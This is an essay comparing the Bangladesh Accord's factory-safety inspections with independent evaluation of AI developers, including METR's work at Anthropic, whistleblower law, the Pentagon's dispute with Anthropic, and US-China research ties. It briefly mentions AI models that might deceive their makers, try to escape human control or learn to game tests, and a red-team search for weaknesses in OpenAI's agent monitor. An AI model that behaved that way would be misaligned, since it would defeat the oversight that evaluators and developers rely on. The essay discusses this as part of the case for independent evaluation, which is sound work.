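Clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh in May 2013, after the deadliest accident in the garment industry's history. On 23 April, cracks had appeared in Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka with several garment factories. An engineer called it unsafe, and a bank on a lower floor sent its staff home. Factory managers ordered their workers back in the next morning, and the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors working for foreign brands had previously visited some of the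 factories, but they had checked labour conditions, not the building's structure.

Unions and campaigners had much of the text ready before the collapse. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, Gap helped shape an early version in 2011, then announced in October 2012 that it would continue its own monitoring. The disaster changed many companies' minds. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* counts 40 brands among the first signatories, alongside IndustriALL, UNI and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed. Few Bangladeshi garment workers belonged to a union at the time, which is mildly encouraging for AI because few AI engineers belong to one either.

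### What the brands promised

The brands did not own the factories, so they used their orders as leverage. Under the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), each brand had to make its suppliers accept inspections and carry out repairs by a deadline. If a supplier refused, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.

This works much better when many brands sign. Suppose repairs would cost a factory $300,000, and it earns $1 million a year in profit from brands that have signed. Counting one year's profit, the owner saves money by refusing the repairs only if the chance of losing those brands is below 30 per cent. If those brands bring in just $200,000 in profit, the owner saves money by refusing even if all of them leave.

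The brands also had duties towards factories that cooperated. They had to agree prices that made the repairs affordable, or help with loans or direct payments. For the first two years, they had to keep their orders with the main suppliers at roughly their previous level, provided the business remained viable. Without this rule, a brand could have avoided the cost by moving its orders to another country, much as Meta moved its content moderation from Kenya to Ghana.

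A steering committee ran the programme, with up to three seats for the unions, three for the companies and a neutral chair from the ILO. It appointed a chief safety inspector who could not also work for a company, a union or a factory. The companies paid for the programme in proportion to their production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. But the committee could not interfere with when the inspector visited or what the inspector published, unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. Inspectors can therefore be reasonably independent of the companies that pay them, so long as no single company can dismiss them or withhold a report.

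Inspectors had two weeks to send their findings to the factory, the brands and the workers' representatives, and the public got the report within six weeks. Workers could complain to the inspector in confidence and could refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed to be unsafe, without losing pay. If a factory closed for repairs, it had to keep paying its staff for up to six months, because otherwise workers who reported a crack might have lost their wages.

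### Taking a brand to arbitration

The unions could also act against a brand that neglected its duties. A complaint went first to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to arbitration, in which private judges give a binding decision. The winner could ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce that decision. Although the Accord was a private contract, enforcement was much easier because of the New York Convention, a treaty under which more than 170 states recognise foreign arbitration awards.

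Alford (2013), in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*, welcomed the brands' commitment but criticised the drafting of the arbitration clause. The clause named neither a place for the hearings nor an institution to run them, so a reluctant company could dispute those points before any discussion of the factories.

IndustriALL and UNI used the clause in 2016, when they brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They said the brands had not made suppliers complete repairs on time and had not helped pay for them. One brand settled in December 2017. The other settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers. The terms kept both brands' names secret, so customers could not punish them. Still, the unions made a multinational pay for its conduct abroad,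 which is generally not possible under an ordinary framework agreement.

More than a year passed between the complaints and the settlements. An AI developer could release several models in that time, so an arbitrator would need the power to order a temporary halt within days.

### What happened in the factories

The Danish fashion company Bestseller, which has signed every version of the agreement, says that ten years of the programme produced 56,000 assessments and 140,000 corrected hazards across 2,400 factories (Textile Insights, 2025). The hazard total doesn't reflect severity, because a missing exit sign and an overloaded column each count as one hazard.

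In *Regulating factory safety in the Bangladeshi garment industry*, James, Miles and colleagues (2018) studied the inspections and concluded that private regulation can improve safety even where the state does little to support it. They also warn against dismissing an approach in which inspectors try to bring a factory into compliance before punishing it. The Accord's inspectors needed to do both. According to Partners for Dignity & Rights (2020), many factories had never been visited by a qualified safety expert, so some owners may not have known what was wrong. But the group also considers the threat of lost business critical to enforcement.

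Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), in *The Effect of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, found that working conditions improved after Rana Plaza. Women's wages rose at first but fell in the longer run, and women became less likely to have a formal contract. They estimated what would have happened without the reforms by using six rounds of Bangladesh's national labour survey to build a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other industries that had followed a similar path before 2013. Their results reflect everything that changed after the collapse, including a higher minimum wage and brands' growing reluctance to use small subcontractors, so we cannot tell from them how much of the improvement, or of the later fall in wages, came from the Accord.

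The agreement has outlived its original five-year term. Since June 2020, the work in Bangladesh has been carried out by the RMG Sustainability Council, a national body controlled jointly by factory owners, brands and unions. By September 2026, 300 brands from 26 countries had signed the current version, the most so far, according to the International Accord (2026). They buy from more than 2,000 factories with over 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

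Extending the International Accord to Pakistan took a decade of campaigning. The Accord reported that by 2025 its engineers had inspected more than 245 factories and the brands were buying from over 645 suppliers there. Workers had filed 85 complaints by late June that year, 58 of them about health and safety, according to Just Style. The Pakistani agreement now runs to the end of 2026 and then renews automatically for three years. Brands must comply with the contract while it lasts, but they can decline to sign the next one. Four, including Hugo Boss and LPP, have indicated that they will not sign the extension, according to IndustriALL.

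### The rival that companies ran themselves

Walmart, Gap, Target and other North American companies stayed out of the Accord and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Like the Accord, the Alliance inspected factories and expected its members to stop buying from any that refused to make repairs. But no union was a party to the Alliance, so no union could take a member company to arbitration.

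The best experiment on private enforcement in Bangladesh tested the Alliance, not the Accord. A 2013 change in Bangladeshi law strengthened the requirement for factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, and the Alliance's 29 member companies agreed to enforce it. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau randomly chose about half of 84 factories to enter the enforcement programme at once, while the rest waited, and followed them all for about ten months.

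Factories in the programme complied better with the law and became slightly safer on objective measures. Boudreau found no detectable loss of efficiency, according to Columbia Business School. The gains were largest in factories that were already well managed. This is stronger causal evidence than any available for the Accord, because the factories that went first were chosen at random. However, the companies were only enforcing a rule that the state had written.

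The experiment also weakens the argument that private enforcement works only when unions can sue. By the end of 2018, both programmes reported completing about nine tenths of the repairs that their first inspections had required. But some factories supplied members of both, and the Alliance was under pressure from constant comparisons by the Accord's supporters. The Alliance's members probably would not have done as much alone, given that Gap had preferred its own monitoring in 2012. When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, its members' suppliers lost a source of pressure that the Accord's successors still provide.

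### METR at Anthropic

AI has no equivalent of the Accord yet, though outside evaluators have begun to work inside a leading developer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators access similar to an employee's so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR as the first to receive this access. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators who have technical expertise, own none of its shares and do not depend on it for money.

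METR was already working inside Anthropic when Amodei made his promise. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, models may improve faster than anyone can test them, and METR tried to measure whether this was already happening at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

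They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main statistical estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

The public has to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and the assessment discloses that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was removed. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that there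 were redactions and whether they mattered.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The second reason deserves some weight. A report on a factory's missing fire door doesn't lead others to build less safe factories, but a rival might well speed up after reading how Anthropic did. That doesn't mean Anthropic alone should decide what to remove. A neutral reviewer could read the full text and rule on each redaction, and the committee that handles complaints could keep the complete version.

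METR told the public something Anthropic had not disclosed, that the company's public risk report in August understated the overall acceleration of its research by AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The public report said that AI had sped up research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version, which gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

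In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could only publish its opinion, whereas under an agreement like the Accord, a union could have taken the disagreement to a committee with 21 days to settle it.

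### How independent the inspectors are

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. It has too few people, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Some of METR's staff have close friends at AI companies, and it works from a building that hosts some of those companies' employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot make its supervisor leave.

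Some of METR's conduct counts in its favour. It takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models. It disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of the assessment team, who declined, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. It has also publicly criticised Anthropic before, finding in a May review that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

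Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. METR notes that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. The Accord's inspector did not have this problem, because a factory that shut the inspector out would lose its customers. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed a multi-year contract with the same evaluator, none could easily replace it with a more lenient one after a bad report.

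The table compares the main parts of the Accord with what AI had in late 2026:

| The Accord | Nearest equivalent in AI | What AI would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Rival brands under one contract | A White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators | Identical duties that somebody can enforce |
| An inspector no company could dismiss | METR's access at Anthropic | A fixed term, and pay from a common fund |
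| Full reports in public within six weeks | METR's published conclusions | A neutral decision on redactions |
| Follow-up visits to check repairs | OpenAI's announcement that it had fixed flaws found by METR and Redwood Research | A second inspection |
| Loss of orders | None | Large customers willing to leave |
| Binding arbitration | None | A party with the right to complain, and fast hearings |

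The fourth row refers to a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the live system, but METR had not verified this, whereas garment inspectors would have returned to check.

### Whether anyone can inspect a model

Engineers can measure a column and calculate the load it will bear, using standards refined over decades of accidents, but nobody can do the same for an AI model's willingness to deceive its makers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. Models may also have learned to do well on the tests themselves.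 An auditor's certificate could then give false comfort, as the brands' audits did before Rana Plaza.

This objection is serious if inspectors have to judge whether a model is safe, but it matters much less if they only have to check whether a company did what it promised. An inspector can establish from records whether a test took place before a release, who saw the result, and whether the promised filters were running. An expert in biology can judge whether the testers used the strongest version of the model, even if nobody can say exactly how much danger a given score represents.

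METR's work this year shows how much information is already available to inspect. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in February and March in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) examined scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its researchers. It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. This is fairly limited evidence for judging a powerful model, and Anthropic had the right to edit the summary, but METR saw much more than a customer does.

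Rana Plaza also weakens the objection, because the engineer saw the cracks and gave the right warning but had no power to keep the workers out. Better measurements of AI risk would be very valuable, but they would not by themselves stop a company that had decided to go ahead.

### What buyers could withhold

An AI developer has far more customers than a garment factory, and many of them are individuals who will never sign an agreement. Governments, banks, hospitals and large software companies are the buyers best placed to act together. They could agree to buy only from developers that admit an evaluator and act on its findings by a deadline. Many could switch developers easily because they already use models from more than one.

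The calculation is the same as in Bangladesh, but the sums are much larger. If delaying a model by a month would cost its developer $500 million in profit, the buyers' threat to leave would work only if those who had signed brought in more than that and the developer believed they would leave. They might not, because a bank that gave up the best model while its competitors kept it would be at a disadvantage. The buyers would therefore also need a binding agreement with one another to leave.

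Cloud providers have more leverage over any one developer but less reason to use it. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, so punishing those developers would hurt their own investments. Google and Microsoft also build rival models, so a developer they cut off could reasonably suspect their motives.

### Who protects an employee who reports a breach

Inspectors miss a great deal unless insiders tell them where to look. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has barred AI developers from punishing some employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the bill. Because the law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, a report that a company had skipped a promised test could be protected. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send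 monthly updates to the person who made the report. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, which is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer or a contractor's data worker who notices a skipped test may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. The European Union's whistleblower directive is broader. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. As in Britain, though, it protects people only if they report a recognised kind of wrongdoing through an approved channel.

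None of these laws clearly provides for independent evaluators. Senate Bill 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to METR. An employee who reports a concern to METR may have less protection than one who reports it to the government, even if the company invited METR in. One of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October says his conversations with METR were the reason. The Accord's drafters avoided this gap by having the inspector receive workers' complaints. Developers could do the same by guaranteeing, in their contracts with evaluators and staff, that any employee may speak to the evaluator in confidence and that an arbitrator will hear any claim of retaliation.

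## Where national governments block professional networks

China and the United States have both made it harder for AI professionals to meet and share technical knowledge, and in 2026 the American government punished a company for keeping limits that engineers at rival companies had publicly defended. An engineer in San Francisco who tells an outside evaluator about a skipped test mainly risks her job, while a senior engineer in Hangzhou may need the state's permission to meet that evaluator and has no independent union to turn to afterwards.

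### One legal union

Chinese law allows only one trade union organisation, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party leads and which has roughly 300 million members. Employees can form a branch at their workplace only if the union at the next level up approves. In July 2018 workers at Jasic Technology, a maker of welding equipment in Shenzhen, tried to set up a branch. The company dismissed several of them, and police detained about thirty workers and supporters who protested. Students from leading universities travelled south to help, and police detained many of them too.

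The federation does not belong to the International Trade Union Confederation, the main world body of national union centres, and its sector unions generally stay outside the global union federations. Several of the global federations have held talks with it since the 2000s because the multinationals they deal with employ so many people in China. Hong Kong's independent union confederation used to provide another link to the mainland, but its members voted to disband it in October 2021, the year after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city.

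A framework agreement can therefore cover a Chinese plant on paper, but the only union federation that could lawfully take up a complaint there answers to the Party. The Party can make the federation effective when it wants to. In 2006 the federation organised Walmart's Chinese stores, although the company had long resisted unions in the United States. A safety norm might spread through the federation in the same way, but only as government policy.

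### What 996.ICU achieved

Chinese programmers got further by avoiding unions. In March 2019 an anonymous developer created a page called 996.ICU on GitHub, a website where programmers around the world share code. The name meant that working from nine to nine, six days a week, could put people in intensive care. Chinese law generally limits overtime to 36 hours a month, so the schedule was illegal. Programmers used the page to list employers that demanded it, and supporters drafted a software licence that barred companies breaking labour law from using the code. More than 200,000 users endorsed the page within weeks.

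Web browsers made by Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese companies soon blocked the page. Blocking all of GitHub would have done more damage, because China's technology companies depended on it. The government had tried that in January 2013 and restored access within days after developers complained. But Microsoft owned GitHub and did business in China, so it was open to pressure. In April 2019, Microsoft and GitHub employees published a letter supporting the protest and asking Microsoft to keep the page uncensored. The page stayed up, though Microsoft may never have intended to remove it.

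The effect on working hours is harder to trace. In August 2021 China's Supreme People's Court and labour ministry published a set of cases that treated 996 as unlawful, and ByteDance and Kuaishou dropped regular weekend work that summer. But Beijing was already tightening control of technology companies for many other reasons, and long hours remained common. The practice spread abroad faster than the protest against it, and by 2025 some AI start-ups in San Francisco were advertising for people willing to work 996.

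### Who may travel

China has long controlled foreign travel by state company executives and scientists in sensitive fields. In May 2026 it was extending these controls to leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, who needed official approval to go abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). By September the restrictions had reached founders of well-known start-ups, and some executives' spouses and children needed approval even for short trips, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？*. This was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear how many families the rules affected.

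New national rules also took effect on 15 September. Officials can now bar people who break technology export rules from leaving China if they think those people may endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn only from individual cases how broadly officials interpret such terms (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Until then, cautious engineers will probably decline some invitations that officials would have approved.

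The United States mainly restricts who can enter. A presidential proclamation in 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported China's military technology programme, and officials revoked more than 1,000 visas within months. In May 2025 the Secretary of State promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively", though President Trump later said many more Chinese students would be welcome. Such reversals make it hard to plan a research visit and even harder to plan a career.

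### What they may tell each other

Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen within the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). A chip designer may need a licence before showing certain designs to a Chinese colleague. The rule exempts published information and basic research intended for publication, so a paper describing a safety test can circulate freely, but unpublished details may not be exempt.

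The Entity List makes private cooperation riskier still. Companies generally need a licence to send American technology to an organisation on the list, even if they could freely send the same technology to others in China. In January 2025 the United States added Zhipu, which eight months earlier had been the only Chinese developer to sign the Seoul safety commitments. In March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host the 2024 meeting where scientists named their red lines. The US government gave military reasons for both decisions, and they may have been good ones, but the two organisations had been among the most willing in China to discuss catastrophic risks with foreigners.

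China restricts the flow of information in the other direction. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in software around the world, and reported it to the American foundation that maintained the tool. Security professionals everywhere expect this, because the maintainer has to write the fix. The following month China's technology ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months for not promptly telling the ministry too. Rules in effect since that September also forbade people in China to share undisclosed flaws with foreigners other than the product's supplier.

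### Sanctions at journals and conferences

Scientific societies registered in the United States have to obey its sanctions, and some have gone further than the law required. In May 2019, shortly after the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) told its journals not to use Huawei employees as reviewers. Lawyers feared that the exemption for published work would not cover peer review, because reviewers read papers before publication. Chinese academics resigned from IEEE editorial boards, and the China Computer Federation suspended contact with one of the IEEE's societies. The IEEE lifted the restriction within a week, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

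NeurIPS made a similar mistake in 2026. Its handbook, released on 23 March, barred papers from sanctioned institutions and linked to a government search tool that covered far more organisations than the conference had to exclude. For example, the tool included Huawei because Americans may not invest in it, but a conference may still accept its papers. Senior researchers resigned from their NeurIPS roles, and the China Computer Federation again urged its members to disengage, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

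On 27 March, China's main association of scientists and engineers stopped funding travel to NeurIPS and stopped counting NeurIPS papers as results in its funding programmes (Reuters, *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*). This made the association a gatekeeper like the medical journal editors, but it used its power to pull researchers out of an international network.

The organisers apologised that day. They blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, said they had never meant to go beyond the law, and replaced the link, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore who had refused to review papers in protest, welcomed the correction but still objected to American control over academic publishing. Some researchers wanted the foundation that runs NeurIPS to leave the United States.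 Holding the meeting abroad would help people who cannot get American visas, but the foundation would still have to follow American sanctions unless it also moved its legal home.

The dispute has not split the conference. NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris. The organising committee listed by NeurIPS (2026) includes people from Peking University and Ant Group. Liu Tieyan will be the first invited speaker from a mainland Chinese university or research institute, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), an article on the portal NetEase. In both disputes the organisers retreated quickly because they needed Chinese authors and reviewers, and because the law allowed it. If a sanction had applied to them, they would have had to comply.

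### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Reis expects states to rely on powerful companies. The American government's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a state may also try to stop a company it relies on from restraining itself.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026 that their concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would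 declare it a supply chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to national security, or he might treat Claude as essential to national security and use an emergency law to make the company provide it without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military. The court called the contractor ban a "secondary boycott", a tactic that American law forbids unions from using.

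Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March, and again on 27 August after seeing the government's evidence. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so the government's only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

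The appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the other law. In April it declined to suspend the Pentagon's decision, and on 25 September it upheld the decision two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would grant the request (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s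 Case Next?*).

For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Judge Lin's ruling still blocks the wider measures. Anthropic has kept both restrictions, though it told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Any smaller developer considering a similar refusal will have noticed that figure. The professional network gave some help in court, where employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But those employees could not prevent their employers from offering the Pentagon an alternative.

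The restrictions were also weaker than they sounded in the dispute. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use.

### When a joint slowdown counts as collusion

If Anthropic's rivals had agreed to refuse the same contract, they might have faced a different legal problem under American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement to produce less as illegal without weighing its benefits. If three leading developers agreed to hold back their next models for six months, they would say they were protecting the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price because, it argued, cheap engineering could be dangerous.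 The Court ruled that a profession could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

A shared safety test would be easier to defend in court. If developers agreed to let the same outside laboratory test their models, but each remained free to decide when to release, a court would probably weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. The law also allows competitors to jointly ask the government to act, so the staff and executives who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July faced little legal risk.

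European law is stricter about agreements to hold back technology but more flexible in allowing exemptions. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, even though their cars met the legal standard. AI developers that agreed to slow down for safety would have a more sympathetic reason and could seek an exemption, but they would have to prove that consumers shared in the benefits. China's antitrust law also forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict new technology, with some exceptions.

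American antitrust law gives employees more freedom to coordinate than their employers. Unions are generally exempt while they pursue their members' interests, and the exemption would probably cover a joint strike over protection for people who report hazards. Unions can lose the exemption by combining with employers, as a New York electricians' union did in a 1945 case after it helped local companies shut out competitors. A pledge to resign would therefore be riskier if executives helped write it than if staff wrote it alone.

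Independent contractors are in a weaker position. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of self-employed lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. Data workers could face the same problem, because online platforms often treat them as self-employed.

Governments could remove much of this uncertainty. The US Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and Congress could exempt a specified safety agreement. But the companies would then need government help for a measure they had hoped to take on their own.

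### How much the two countries still write together

Joint research between American and Chinese institutions has held up better than the political disputes might suggest. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that they produced about four times as many joint AI papers in 2021 as in 2010, more than any other pair of countries, though the number grew by only 2.1 per cent from 2020 to 2021. WIRED later found that such papers made up about 3 per cent of those at NeurIPS in both 2024 (134 of 4,497) and 2025 (141 of 5,290).

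Figures for AI safety are scarcer. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 40 per cent of AI safety papers from 2017 to 2022 had an American author and about 12 per cent a Chinese one. Papers with both therefore made up at most about 12 per cent, and probably far less. The Observatory counted a broad range of work on reliability and fairness as well as research on dangerous abilities.

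Counts of this kind go by employer, so a paper by two Chinese citizens at Stanford is classed as American. The 3 per cent figure greatly understates how close personal ties are. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. A norm can pass between former classmates in the two countries without either of them publishing anything, though nobody can measure how often this happens.

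### Why Pugwash kept working

Scientists kept talking across a more dangerous divide during the Cold War. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including three from the Soviet Union and one from China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. They attended as individuals and spoke in private, so they could try out ideas without committing their governments to them. The meetings continued through the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, although Chinese scientists stayed away from the early 1960s until the mid-1980s.

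Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) describes what these contacts achieved. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, American scientists argued against missile defences to sceptical Soviet colleagues. Some of the Soviet scientists came to agree over the next few years and took the argument to officials in Moscow, well before the 1972 treaty.

In another case scientists went further and checked what a state was doing themselves. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and that July American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the previous year, and the instruments could help show that it was keeping its word. No treaty required this, and the American government was still testing nuclear weapons.

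Evangelista's explanation is that a closed state can be easier to influence than an open one if somebody can reach its leader. In the United States, scientists could lobby almost anyone, but so could their opponents, and a new policy needed a broad coalition. In the Soviet Union, very few people had access to the leader, but if he accepted an idea, the state could act on it quickly. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, helped arrange the monitoring in Kazakhstan. When Gorbachev later opened up Soviet politics, military officers and other critics could also argue their case, and the scientists lost some of their advantage.

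China's system resembles the Soviet one in this respect, and some of its AI scientists are well placed. In 2024, Xi Jinping publicly answered a letter from Andrew Yao, who signed the Beijing red lines. This is evidence of access, but not of whether Xi takes advice on AI safety. Travel controls need not end contact with foreign scientists, since Soviet scientists attended Pugwash even though they needed permission. But the state chose who went, and a scientist who wanted to go again had good reason not to embarrass it.

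The comparison is weaker for companies. Engineers at OpenAI and Alibaba have commercial reasons to say little even when both governments would let them talk, while the physicists at Pugwash had state secrets to protect but weren't selling products. An instrument placed outside a data centre also cannot detect whether a developer has run a safety test.

### What still reaches China

| Network | Access to China in late 2026 | What it can carry |
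|---|---|---|
| Global unions | Talks with the official federation | Information about working conditions, but no independent complaints |
| Staff campaigns | Public websites such as GitHub, unless Chinese companies or the state block them | Publicity and moral support |
| Conferences and journals | Open to most Chinese institutions | Published research, including ways of testing models |
| Meetings of senior experts | Open to those whom the Chinese state allows to take part | Shared terms, and proposals for officials |

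Testing methods are probably the easiest safety practice to share, because a Chinese developer can use a published test without needing a licence or a visa. The methods would also suit Chinese regulators. Guo and Zhang found that "evaluation/testing" was second only to "stability" among the terms most closely tied to *anquan* in official Chinese texts, so testing need not seem foreign. Regulators might still prefer to use the tests on political content.

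Warnings are much harder to pass on. If an engineer in Hangzhou found that a new model could break into widely used software, she could tell the software's maker, but she generally could not tell a safety researcher in London until the flaw was public.

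## How treaties do the same work, and how the two routes compare

The engineer in Hangzhou could warn a researcher in London more safely if a treaty between their governments specified what she may report and to whom. A treaty could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law and guarantee that evaluators can travel, which no professional network can do for itself. But a treaty has to get through five steps of its own before it changes what any developer does.

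### From negotiation to penalties

Governments first have to negotiate a text, and a few determined states can block it because UN talks usually aim for consensus. Negotiations on a plastics treaty broke down in Geneva in August 2025 after 12 days without progress on the text, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*.

States then have to ratify the treaty. A signature mostly expresses an intention, and many countries need a vote in parliament before the treaty binds them. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting have to agree. Each treaty also sets the number of ratifications it needs to take effect. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests must be ratified by all 44 countries on its list of states with nuclear reactors, so any one of them can block it, and it is still not in force. If the required number is low, a treaty can take effect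 without the countries that matter.

In the third step, each government has to impose the rules on its own developers through national law, because a treaty binds states rather than companies. The main advantage of treaties over networks is that a national law covers every developer in the country, including those that would never have followed the rules voluntarily. In the fourth step, somebody has to check compliance, and in the fifth, other states have to be willing to punish a breach, for example by restricting trade.

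Treaties can take years to come into force. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* notes that governments adopted an agreement against tobacco smuggling in 2012 and that it took effect in 2018. Leading AI developers release several generations of models in six years.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the broadest review of the evidence in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects numerically, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier says only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered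 53 treaties.

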